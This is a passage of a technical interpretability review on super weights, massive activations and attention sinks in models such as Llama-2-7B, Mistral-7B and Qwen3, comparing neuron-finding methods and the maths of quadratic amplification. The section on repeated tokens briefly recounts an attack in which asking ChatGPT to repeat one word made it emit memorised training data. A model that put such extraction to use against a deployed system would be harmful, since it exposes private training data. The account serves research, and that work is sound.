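Phi-3-mini seems to have the most super weights, with six, but they belong to only two neurons, each writing to the same three coordinates. In every other model on the list, all the super weights write to one coordinate. The super weights of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B stayed in the same places after instruction tuning.

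Yu and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs no calibration set, but it still needs a prompt containing a token that triggers the neuron. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether the choice of prompt matters. They ran 1,000 random passages from Wikipedia articles through OLMo-1B and recorded which entries of the down matrices produced the largest spikes. Nine entries did so in all 1,000 passages, and the next most consistent entry did so in 63.3 per cent. The set stopped changing after about 100 passages.

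A single prompt would therefore have revealed all nine constant entries, perhaps along with a few that depend on the text. The nine lie between layers 1 and 12, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for an OLMo-1B model, both in layer 1. Their test is stricter, and an entry can produce a spike on every input without meeting it.

### Ranking neurons by their activation

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) identified outsized neurons from their activations alone. They gave each model the special start token in first position, because that input produced massive activations in every model family they examined. They then found the early layer where activations first become very large and sorted its neurons by activation size. They call the gate and up rows of the top few neurons, usually five, "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, the rows of five neurons make up about 0.0005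 per cent of the model's parameters.

The top five neurons in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B are, in order, 7890, 10411, 1192, 8731 and 5843. The chat version has the same five in the same order.

The ranking always returns five neurons, even if none is outsized. Oh, Shin and Oh list five even for each Gemma-2 model, where activations peak at much lower values than in the other families. The ranking also relies on the activation, which includes the up row but not the down column, so moving a factor of $c$ between the two can change the order. A neuron with a long up row and a short down column would rank too high. Yu and colleagues' method can make the same error when it picks the largest activation, although the product it is ultimately meant to find, $a_j d_{kj}$, doesn't depend on $c$.

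### Two measures that combine all three weight vectors

Sun, Canziani and colleagues started from the output. For each stream coordinate $k$, they combined the weights of all neurons in a layer into one matrix,

$$U_k = \sum_j d_{kj}\; g_j u_j^{\top}$$

which describes how the layer's output at coordinate $k$ depends on its input when the gates are wide open. They then took the Frobenius norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. No text is necessary, and $c$ cancels out. The learned scales still have to go into the rows first.

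Across all the feed-forward networks of Llama-2-7B, the coordinates with exceptionally large norms were exactly those of the massive activations. These large norms appeared only in the layers that create the massive activations and in those that remove them near the end of the model. A weights-only search of the whole model should therefore find neurons in both groups of layers. The search should not be limited to layer 1, because the same researchers found that the massive activations begin in layer 3 of Llama-2-13B, in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, and in layer 6 of Qwen3-8B.

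This measure identifies coordinates and not neurons, but one can work back from it. A single neuron contributes a matrix of norm $|d_{kj}|\,\|g_j\|\,\|u_j\|$, so sorting the neurons by this quantity for a coordinate with a large norm gives a list of candidates. Building 4,096 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries for each layer would be slow. The expanded form

$$\|U_k\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} d_{ki}\,d_{kj}\,(g_i\cdot g_j)(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

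needs only the dot products between rows, and one calculation of those serves every coordinate in the layer. The terms with $i\neq j$ also show whether two large neurons reinforce or oppose each other at that coordinate.

Mao and colleagues worked from the input instead. In each of the six models they studied, a single coordinate of the normalised input controls whether the massive activations appear. Their procedure combines a short run of the model with a calculation from the weights:

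1. Feed the model a few sequences of five random tokens, without the special start token. Find the feed-forward network whose average output for the first token has an entry above 100 that is also more than 10 times the median.
2. Compare the average inputs to that network for the first and second tokens. The controlling coordinate, $i^*$, is the one where they differ most, and the sign of the difference gives the direction that matters.
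3. Give each neuron the coefficient $\alpha_j = g_{ji^*}\,u_{ji^*}\,\|d_j\|$, or zero if pushing the coordinate in that direction would close the gate.
4. Take the three neurons with the largest coefficients, and keep those whose down columns have a cosine above 0.9 in size with the network's actual output for the first token.

In Llama-2-7B the controlling coordinate is 310, and the neurons that pass are 10411 and 7890. In Llama-3.2-1B the coordinate is 894, and neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98 per cent of the sum of the squared coefficients.

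The coefficient avoids both problems with raw norms. A change of $c$ cancels between $u_{ji^*}$ and $\|d_j\|$. Folding in the learned scale multiplies every neuron's coefficient by the same $w_{i^*}^2$, so the ranking stays the same. But the coefficient measures each neuron's response to only one coordinate and ignores the rest of the row.

### Where the methods agree, and the case of neuron 10411

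Every method that identifies individual neurons in Llama-2-7B finds neuron 7890. In Llama-2-13B, the neuron with the super weight, 7678, also has the largest activation in Oh, Shin and Oh's ranking. The same is true of neuron 7310 in Mistral-7B and neuron 808 in Phi-3-mini. Both groups read the same activations, so these matches are weaker evidence than a match between activations and weights. Oh, Shin and Oh's activation ranking puts neurons 2427 and 198 first in Llama-3-8B, and Mao and colleagues' weight-based coefficients give the same two for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model.

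Neuron 7310 also comes first in one of the experts of Mixtral-8x7B. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two separately trained models would be unlikely to share such an index. The match suggests that Mixtral's experts began as copies of Mistral-7B's feed-forward networks.

Neuron 10411 in Llama-2-7B is a less settled case. It has the second-largest activation in Oh, Shin and Oh's ranking, but Mao and colleagues list it ahead of 7890. Their order probably reflects the size of the coefficient, since their lists for other models aren't in numerical order. Both rankings can be right, because only the coefficient includes the down norm, and a longer down column could put 10411 first by coefficient. The coefficient also depends only on coordinate 310, while the activation depends on the whole input.

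Yu and colleagues list no super weight for neuron 10411. They may have stopped searching because removing the entry at neuron 7890 had reduced the massive activations enough.

It is only partly clear whether neuron 10411 also stands out by norm, since Li and colleagues name only neuron 7890. A vector's norm is at least as large as the absolute value of any of its entries, so the product $\|g_j\|\,\|u_j\|\,\|d_j\|$ is at least as large as $|\alpha_j|$. A neuron with one of the layer's largest coefficients must therefore have a large product of norms. Its gate norm may still be ordinary, because the up row and the down column could account for most of the product. Running the short program above would show whether 10411 has an unusually large gate norm.

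### Searching for large single weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried a still simpler method, which skips the neurons and sorts all the individual weights by size. The down matrices contained 80 per cent of the ten largest weights and 52 per cent of the hundred largest. But in five models for which they had no published coordinates, zeroing the weights they chose by size had no measurable effect.

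The tested models included Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues found dominant neurons in both families at the same sizes, namely neuron 1417 in the Llama model and neurons 5601, 3295 and 3750 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. So the null result doesn't mean that these models lack outsized neurons. The search may have selected the wrong entries, or removing single entries may have too little effect when several neurons or coordinates contribute to the same effect. Yu and colleagues had already noted that the super weight of Llama-7B is not its largest weight.

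The size of a single entry in a down column is weak evidence of its role, partly because scale can be moved between the up row and the down column. Multiplying the up row by $c > 1$ and dividing the down column by $c$ shrinks every entry in the column without changing what the model computes.

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the sizes of the weights in each matrix and examines the weights that don't fit it. In all eight cases with weights available layer by layer, from four model families, a few weights lay far outside the curve. In Pythia-70m, an ungated model, the largest was 1.2 by the end of training, 14.3 times the 99th percentile. The paper calls these outliers super-weights, but here too, extreme size is not evidence that the model depends on them.

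### What each method needs

| Method | Input needed | Effect of the learned scales | Effect of exchanging $c$ between up and down | Result in Llama-2-7B, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate norm (Li and colleagues) | none | fold in first | none | a small set, including 7890 |
| Up norm (Li and colleagues) | none | fold in first | changes the ranking | a small set, including 7890 |
| Spikes around the down matrix (Yu and colleagues) | one prompt | already included | can change the neuron selected | entry [2533, 7890] |
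| Largest activations (Oh, Shin and Oh) | the start token | already included | changes the ranking | 7890, 10411, 1192, 8731, 5843 |
| Norm of $U_k$ (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | none | fold in first | none | the coordinates of the massive activations |
| Coefficient $\alpha_j$ (Mao and colleagues) | a few random sequences, to find the layer and coordinate | same factor for every neuron | none | 10411, 7890 |

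None of these methods needs labelled data or a gradient, unlike those that estimate a neuron's effect on the loss.

Mao and colleagues' method might work without any input text. In the spike layer of Llama-3.2-1B, they computed the coefficients for each of the 2,048 input coordinates and measured how much a single neuron dominated. On their scale, 0 means that all neurons contribute equally and 9.011 means that one neuron contributes everything. The average coordinate scored 2.908. Coordinate 894 scored 9.009, the highest, so in this layer they could have found both the coordinate and the neuron from the weights alone. Scanning every layer this way would remove the need to run the model first, but in another layer a single neuron might dominate a coordinate without producing any massive activation.

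## Which tokens set them off, and why the first one does

Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the normalised input and neuron 7890's gate row, and the dot product of the input with the neuron's up row, at each position in a text. Only the first token had both a high positive cosine, which opens the gate, and a very large dot product. Later tokens either matched the gate row poorly or had a negligible dot product, so the neuron's output was almost zero.

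The two readings are the same finding, because the gate and up rows of these neurons are nearly parallel and an input that matches one also matches the other. The outsized neurons in layer 1's feed-forward network respond most strongly to one input direction, the trigger direction. The question is why the first token's vector, and hardly any other, points in that direction when it reaches the network.

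### Nearly every token works at position 0

Because of the causal mask, the stream at position 0 depends on the first token alone. Placing each vocabulary item there once therefore covers every text a model could receive, and for Llama-2-7B that takes only 32,000 runs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this for seven models and counted the spike tokens, meaning tokens that acquire massive activations:

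| Model | Vocabulary | Spike tokens at position 0 | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.40% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.40% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

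The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions. Most of the items that don't spike at position 0 are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for them, are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. So being at position 0 is not quite enough to make a token spike, and its embedding must also have some property that trained embeddings share.

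All seven models are Llama or Qwen models, and at least one model from another family behaves differently. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the special start token and measured the percentage of attention heads that gave position 0 more than 30 per cent of their attention:

| Model | All layers, with start token | All layers, without | Layer 2 onwards, with | Layer 2 onwards, without |
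|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.39 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 91.53 | 90.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 96.71 | 96.69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 87.91 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, the start token makes a difference only in layers 0 and 1. From layer 2 onwards, an ordinary first word attracts just as much attention as the start token. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the sink nearly vanishes when an ordinary word comes first, so it seems to depend on the start token's own embedding.

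Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, so tokens beyond that range cannot attend to the first one. They inferred this by comparing finished models and did not train one to test it. Mao and colleagues found massive activations at random first tokens, with no start token, in the later Ministral-3-3B, so the pattern does not hold for all models from the same company.

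### The fixed-map explanation

Nothing in these models labels position 0. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors that determine attention weights and leaves the value vectors alone. It therefore makes no difference to the first token, whose attention weight on itself is always 1, and the attention output there is

$$\text{Attention}(h_0) = \sum_i O_i V_i\, h_0 = M h_0$$

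where $h_0$ is the first token's normalised vector, and $V_i$ and $O_i$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed linear map steers first tokens towards the trigger direction. A later token's attention output depends on the text before it, so it has no such steady path.

The steering need not be precise, because partial alignment is enough to activate neurons with such large weights. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens still vary when they enter the spike layer (the layer whose feed-forward network produces the massive activations) and become nearly identical only after it.

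This explanation is incomplete because $M$ is linear. If $M$ moves every token's vector some distance towards the trigger direction, it moves the average of ten such vectors by the average of their ten distances. A later token that spread its attention in the same way in every head would therefore be moved about as far as the first one. Something else has to differ at later positions. Different heads might pick out different tokens, or averaging might remove something that the neurons need.

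### The averaging explanation

Li and colleagues start from the fact that averaging reduces variance. At a later token, each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. With equal weights on $n$ independent vectors, the variance of each coordinate falls to $1/n$ of its original size. The first token keeps its full variance because it can attend only to itself.

They checked this in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B by running many sequences of random tokens and computing how much each coordinate varied across sequences. The variation was exceptionally high at position 0 and dropped sharply after it. The output matrix that follows preserves this difference, partly because it tends to put larger weights on the coordinates where the first token varies most (the average rank correlation was 0.32).

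Peng and colleagues offer a simple model of the same effect. They treat each value vector as a unit vector with a part that all tokens share and a part of its own:

$$v_j = \alpha\, u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_j$$

Here $u$ is the shared direction, $\alpha$ is the cosine between each value vector and $u$, and the $s_j$ are random directions at right angles to $u$. If a head attends to these vectors with weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

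$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first token the sum is 1, and so is the squared length. For a token that attends equally to four positions, the sum is 1/4. Averaging leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the individual part. The measured lengths of layer 0's attention output, without a start token, follow the prediction:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
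|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

According to Peng and colleagues, the feed-forward networks detect this difference in length. Some of it survives RMSNorm because the model adds the attention output to the token's stream vector before normalising, and a longer output changes the direction of the sum more. But the differences are small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the output at position 1 is only 1 per cent shorter than at position 0, yet the second token is normally not a spike token.

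### Why variance cannot be the trigger itself

Variance is a property of a set of inputs, but a neuron receives one vector at a time, so it cannot respond to variance directly. The special start token has exactly zero variance at position 0, which is why Li and colleagues used random tokens for their measurement, yet it still produces massive activations.

In Llama-2-7B, 99.65 per cent of first tokens become spike tokens, which a wide spread alone would not explain. If first tokens varied evenly around a mean near zero along the gate row, about half would have a negative pre-activation and close the gate. First-token vectors must therefore be shifted in a consistent direction as well as spread out.

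The rare characters in the vocabulary probe don't trigger the neurons even at position 0, where averaging doesn't affect any token.

The averaging explanation is better applied to single vectors. An unaveraged output lies further from the mean output than an averaged one, and the neurons may respond to its position. A fixed start token can be far from the mean even though it never varies.

### Blocking attention and amplifying deviations

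Li and colleagues tried to give a token in the middle of a text the properties of a first token. In one experiment, they changed the attention mask so that token 10 could attend only to itself, while later tokens could still attend to it. Token 10 became a new attention sink in Llama-2-7B, and a token masked the same way became one in Llama-3-8B.

This result is good evidence that position 0 matters only because of the mask. But blocking attention both removes averaging and sends the token's own vector through the fixed map $M$. Explanations based on either effect predict a sink, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Forcing token 10 to attend entirely to token 3 would be more informative, because it would remove averaging without using token 10's own value vector. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

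Their other experiment left the attention weights alone. They computed the mean value vector $\mu$ in each layer from random tokens, and then pushed token 10's attention output $o$ away from it:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

The larger $\lambda$ was, the more attention token 10 received. In a control experiment, multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ produced no sink.

The fixed map explains this result less well, because token 10 became a sink while still attending to a mixture of tokens, so its own vector never passed through $M$ alone. Extra length alone is not enough either, since the control did not produce a sink.

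Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the variance is the critical factor, but their control is evidence against this. Plain rescaling of the output, $\lambda o$, and the centred version, $\mu + \lambda(o-\mu)$, have exactly the same variance across many texts, $\lambda^2$ times the original in every coordinate. They differ only by the constant vector $(\lambda-1)\mu$. Only the centred version creates a sink, and only it changes the output's direction, turning it away from the mean. This suggests that direction is the critical factor.

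The amplification was also large, with $\lambda$ set to 30 in the Llama-3-8B plot. In the cone model, the lengths that Peng and colleagues measured in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B imply that averaging shrinks the individual part by at most a factor of three at position 16. An amplification of 30 therefore shows what the network can respond to, but is a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary text. Both experiments measured the attention that token 10 received, but the reported results don't include the activation of neuron 7890. The neuron very likely fired, since sinks and massive activations appear together in these models.

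### How the first attention layer marks a token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that first tokens and later tokens in Llama-2-7B already form two separate groups after the attention part of layer 0, with a flat boundary between them. A single neuron in that layer's feed-forward part, number 912, separates the groups perfectly. This separation is the consistent shift that variance alone could not produce, and it appears one layer before neuron 7890 fires.

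The heads of layer 0 produce the shift because they mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. A token's query and key vectors are nearly at right angles in this layer, so its score for itself is low and its attention goes to earlier tokens if there are any. The first token can attend only to itself, so the heads use its own value vector, which they seldom do at later positions.

For many tokens in Llama-2-7B, the output of one head is enough to move the token into the first-token group, but the head varies by token. Head 4 does this for many word fragments, such as "Sch" and "Com", and head 30 does it for words such as "elements" and "description".

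This selectivity would solve the problem with the fixed map. Suppose head 4 produces the mark when it reads a token from its own group, but at later positions it usually reads tokens from outside the group. Averaging over those outside tokens would never produce the mark. The two explanations would then describe one process, in which the mask forces each head at the first position to read a token it would otherwise rarely read, and the output has a direction that ordinary mixtures of tokens don't have.

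Yona and colleagues tested the grouping with pairs of tokens from one group. After the feed-forward part of layer 1, the vectors for "Sch Com" had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5, and those for "elements description" had lengths of 19.0 and 14.3. These lengths were well above usual, but a full pair of massive activations in this model has a length of nearly 3,000, so the token pairs seem to have triggered the neurons only weakly. The paper gives no success rate for the method.

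Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping by heads may also be specific to Llama-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that the up matrix of layer 0 already gathers the first-token vectors into a cluster, although the cluster became visible only after they subtracted the output of head 29, which had obscured it. The mark is therefore present before the spike layer in both models, but the heads may not work the same way.

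### Full stops and line breaks

Full stops and line breaks can become spike tokens later in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the learned scales of RMSNorm. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scales, so the scales most enlarge their largest coordinates, and their vectors are longer after normalisation than those of other tokens.

A token with a longer vector has both a longer query and a longer key. Its attention score for itself depends on the product of the two, and softmax then amplifies the difference between that score and its scores for other tokens. In several early heads the token attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it, and so passes through nearly the same fixed map as a first token.

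The self-attention account explains how a full stop can trigger the neurons, but not which full stops do. In Llama-2-7B, only the first full stop or line break triggers them, although a second full stop has the same embedding and should attend to itself just as strongly. Attending to the first one as well would change little, because it would average two nearly identical value vectors. The account also doesn't explain why Llama-2-13B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, has massive activations only at the starting token.

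The bias towards the first full stop also appears in other architectures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In the example text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the large values were concentrated at "Summer" and the first full stop.

Most punctuation never triggers the neurons. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that boundary tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks, receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words. But in the coordinates where massive activations occur, the median magnitude is 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content words. A median would miss a small minority, such as one full stop per text, but it shows that a modest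 amount of extra attention does not indicate a massive activation.

### Repeated tokens

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word over and over could make it start producing unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Yona and colleagues linked this kind of failure to the neurons that respond to the first token.

Suppose that a text has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and that every attention score in a head lies between $-B$ and $B$. The share of attention that the last copy gives to the ordinary tokens is at most

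$$\frac{k\,e^{B}}{k\,e^{B} + n\,e^{-B}} \;\le\; \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B}$$

As $n$ grows, this share falls to zero. The rest of the attention goes to copies of the same token. These copies all have the same value vector in layer 0, so averaging them gives that vector. Rotary encoding changes how attention is divided among the copies but not their average. Yona and colleagues prove that, through the whole transformer, the last copy's vector converges to the one the token would have if it were the entire text.

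Convergence can be slow. With five ordinary tokens and scores between −2 and 2, the bound is still 27 per cent after 1,000 copies. A test on Llama-2-7B compared layer 0's attention output for a lone token with its output for the same token repeated 500 times after a short prefix, using "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The difference shrank visibly even within 500 repetitions.

The repeated tokens then set off the same neurons as the first token:

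| Model | Repeats needed | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting these neurons to zero sharply shortened the vectors of both the start token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons account for much of the length in both cases.

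Some tokens, such as "Another", "bit" and "dust", produced no sinks in Llama-2-7B even when repeated many times. The theorem applies to the limit as the number of repetitions goes to infinity, so these tokens may need more copies than the experiment used. Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved but don't identify them.

Li and colleagues treat repeated tokens as evidence for their account, since averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance. The fixed map predicts the same outcome, because a token that attends only to copies of itself receives $M$ times its own vector. Like the mask experiment, repetition makes a later token resemble the first one both in keeping its variance and in receiving $M$ times its own vector.

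### The learned scales in Qwen3-4B

In Llama-2-7B, the first token needs only two layers to reach the neurons that amplify it. In Qwen3-4B it takes longer, and the normalisation step just before the feed-forward network contributes more. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues place the Qwen3-4B spike in "layer 7". This is probably layer 6 counting from 0, because they also give layer 7 for Qwen3-8B, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues' block numbers point to layer 6.

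Because of the learned scales, a token's vector comes out of RMSNorm longer if its large coordinates coincide with large scales. Before the spike layer, the first token's vector comes out about as long as the others, but in the spike layer it comes out much longer. There, a greater share of its squared length is in the coordinates with the largest scales, and its coordinates match the overall pattern of the scales more closely than other tokens' do.

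The extra length matters because an open gated neuron's activation grows with the square of its input's length. But the scales are the same for every token, so they can only enlarge a difference that already exists. Earlier layers must turn the first token's vector towards the coordinates with large scales. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so that direction cannot come from a fixed embedding. Even so, the spike appeared in the same layer for questions, mathematics and open-ended text, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

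Shi and colleagues also removed each part of the spike layer in turn. Without the normalisation step before the feed-forward network, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward network, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded later. They conclude that the feed-forward network creates and sustains the massive activation, while the normalisation step controls its size.

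The first of these removals takes away both the learned scales and the division by the root mean square, so the length of the feed-forward network's input vector varies from token to token. Keeping the division and setting all the scales to a single common value would isolate the scales' contribution. Large values also emerge without the feed-forward network, which suggests that other layers can partly take over its role.

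The pattern may not extend far beyond Qwen3. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral models, the normalised length of the first token keeps rising after the spike layer, whereas in Qwen3 it peaks there.

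## How a matching input becomes a very large output

When the first token's vector reaches the spike layer's feed-forward network, it points partly in the trigger direction, but none of its entries is extreme yet. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found that the largest entry of the normalised input averaged 8.8 for first tokens, while the massive activations that followed reached about 400. Multiplication inside the gated neurons causes this growth.

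The trained weights cause the very large outputs, whatever the text. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, and values above 1,000 still appeared. When they fed real text to the same architecture with random weights, all values stayed below 10. The causal mask still applied to the noise, so the first position still differed from the others in that it could attend only to itself.

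### Each output coordinate as a quadratic form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the feed-forward network of the spike layer as a "directional quadratic amplifier". Their derivation starts from the network's output at one coordinate $k$ of the stream:

$$y_k = \sum_j d_{kj}\,\text{SiLU}(g_j\cdot h)\,(u_j\cdot h)$$

If the gates are wide open, SiLU returns its input almost unchanged, and the sum becomes

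$$y_k \approx \sum_j d_{kj}\,(g_j\cdot h)(u_j\cdot h) = h^\top U_k\, h$$

Here $U_k=\sum_j d_{kj}\,g_ju_j^\top$ is the matrix whose norm identifies the outlier dimensions. The expression is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two entries of the input, so doubling the input would quadruple the output.

The value $h^\top U_k h$ is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing. One can therefore replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit vectors $s_i$, its eigenvectors, each of which it only stretches or flips. The stretching factors $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. In terms of these,

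$$y_k \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,(s_i\cdot h)^2 = n\sum_i \lambda_i \cos^2(s_i,h)$$

The second step holds because the normalised input has length $\sqrt n$ once we fold the learned scales into the rows, so each dot product is $\sqrt n$ times a cosine.

For most coordinates in Llama-2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. For the outlier dimensions in the spike layer, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Only its term matters for an input that matches its eigenvector $s_\star$, which is the trigger direction:

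$$y_k \approx n\,\lambda_\star\cos^2(s_\star,h)$$

The paper prints the last line of the derivation as $\lambda_\star\sqrt n\,\cos(s_\star,h)$, which does not follow from the line before it, $\lambda_\star(s_\star\cdot h)^2$. With $n=4{,}096$ and a cosine of 0.5, the correct factor multiplying $\lambda_\star$ is 1,024, but the printed expression gives 32. The printed expression also changes sign when $h$ is negated, but a quadratic form does not.

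The factor $n\cos^2$ explains why so few tokens become spike tokens. For an input in a random direction, the squared cosine averages $1/n$, so the factor averages 1 and the output is about as large as $\lambda_\star$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 produces an output about 1,000 times larger.

### What nearly parallel rows contribute

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the large eigenvalue to neurons with unusually large down entries and nearly parallel gate and up rows. The effect of the angle is easiest to see for one neuron. Its symmetric matrix at coordinate $k$ is $\tfrac12 d_k(gu^\top+ug^\top)$, which has at most two eigenvalues other than zero:

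$$\lambda_\pm=\tfrac12\,d_k\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\,\big(\cos(g,u)\pm1\big)$$

Once both rows are scaled to the same length, the eigenvectors lie along $g+u$ and $g-u$. The table gives the eigenvalues as multiples of $d_k\|g\|\|u\|$:

| Cosine of gate and up rows | Eigenvalue along $g+u$ | Eigenvalue along $g-u$ | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 19 |
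| 0.99 | 0.995 | −0.005 | 199 |

The top row is the ordinary neuron, whose two eigenvectors are the directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski found to produce strong positive and strong negative activations. As $g$ and $u$ turn towards each other, the eigenvalue for $g-u$ shrinks towards zero and the eigenvalue for $g+u$ grows by up to a factor of two. The neuron then responds to one direction and always writes with the same sign. If a single neuron supplied the whole matrix, the cosine between $g$ and $u$ would have to be 0.98 for the largest eigenvalue to be 100 times the next.

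This pattern develops during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tracks the absolute value of the cosine between each neuron's gate and up weights, and the average rises steadily.

Liang and colleagues checked a similar calculation against a real outlier in a vision transformer, an older, ungated network that processes patches of an image as tokens. The first feed-forward network with an extreme output produced a value of 880. They kept only the strongest direction of its reading matrix and multiplied three numbers: the direction's strength (18.189), the match between its output and the relevant row of the down matrix (−9.1847), and its match with the input (−5.6165). The product is 938, and including the GELU function reduces it to 884, so one direction out of hundreds accounts for nearly the whole value.

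In that network the input's match enters once. In a gated neuron it enters twice, through the gate row and the up row.

### Why the outlier dimensions spike together

Each outlier dimension has its own matrix $S_k$ and its own dominant eigenvalue, which I will write as $\lambda_k$ below. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these matrices share nearly the same dominant eigenvector. The ratio between two outlier dimensions $k$ and $l$ is then

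$$\frac{y_k}{y_l}\approx\frac{n\,\lambda_k\cos^2(s_\star,h)}{n\,\lambda_l\cos^2(s_\star,h)}=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

The input cancels out.

 A closer match raises every outlier dimension by the same factor, and a poor match lowers them all together.

The averages for Llama-2-7B's two outlier dimensions, 2,557 and −1,507, illustrate this. No paper gives the first token's cosine with the trigger direction in that model, so suppose that it is 0.5. The two eigenvalues are then about 2.50 and −1.47, and other cosines would give these outputs:

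| Cosine with the trigger direction | $n\cos^2$ | Larger outlier dimension | Smaller outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (chance level) | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 102 | −60 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 639 | −377 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 2,557 | −1,507 |

The standard deviations of the two measured values, 141 and 83, are each 5.5 per cent of the corresponding average, which is consistent with a common factor. Equal relative spreads don't prove that the two values rise and fall together, but a shared direction would produce them. The output depends on the square of the cosine, so a change of less than 3 per cent in the cosine changes the output by 5.5 per cent.

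If a single neuron writes nearly all of the output, the fixed ratio can be explained without approximation. The neuron adds a multiple of its down column, so the ratio between two coordinates is the ratio between the matching entries of that column, however far the gate is open. With two or more neurons, the ratio stays fixed if they respond in constant proportion to each other or if their down columns have the same shape. Mao and colleagues found similar shapes in the five models where more than one neuron passed their test. The test makes this result more likely because it keeps only neurons whose down columns closely match the network's output.

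Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern as Llama-2-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found exceptionally large norms of $U_k$ at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, the same coordinates where the model's massive activations appear.

### Tests of the trigger direction

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic account on vision-language models, which take image patches as tokens alongside text. In 10 of the 25 models they studied, some image tokens acquire massive activations in the same outlier dimensions as the first text token, usually in a later layer.

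For the layer responsible, gradient ascent was used to search for the input direction that produces the largest output at the outlier dimension. The calculation kept SiLU, so the result did not depend on assuming that the gates were open. In all six underlying language models, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the dominant eigenvector of the quadratic form.

The full calculation also determines the direction's sign, which a quadratic form cannot do because it gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$. In the real network, the reversed input closes the gates and produces almost no output.

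In most of the models, tokens that later spiked had a median cosine of between 0.08 and 0.62 with the trigger direction, while 99 per cent of other tokens were below 0.05. A cosine of 0.08 is a weak match, but because the output grows with the square of the cosine, it is still at least 2.5 times the output at 0.05. The output at 0.62 is about 150 times the output at 0.05.

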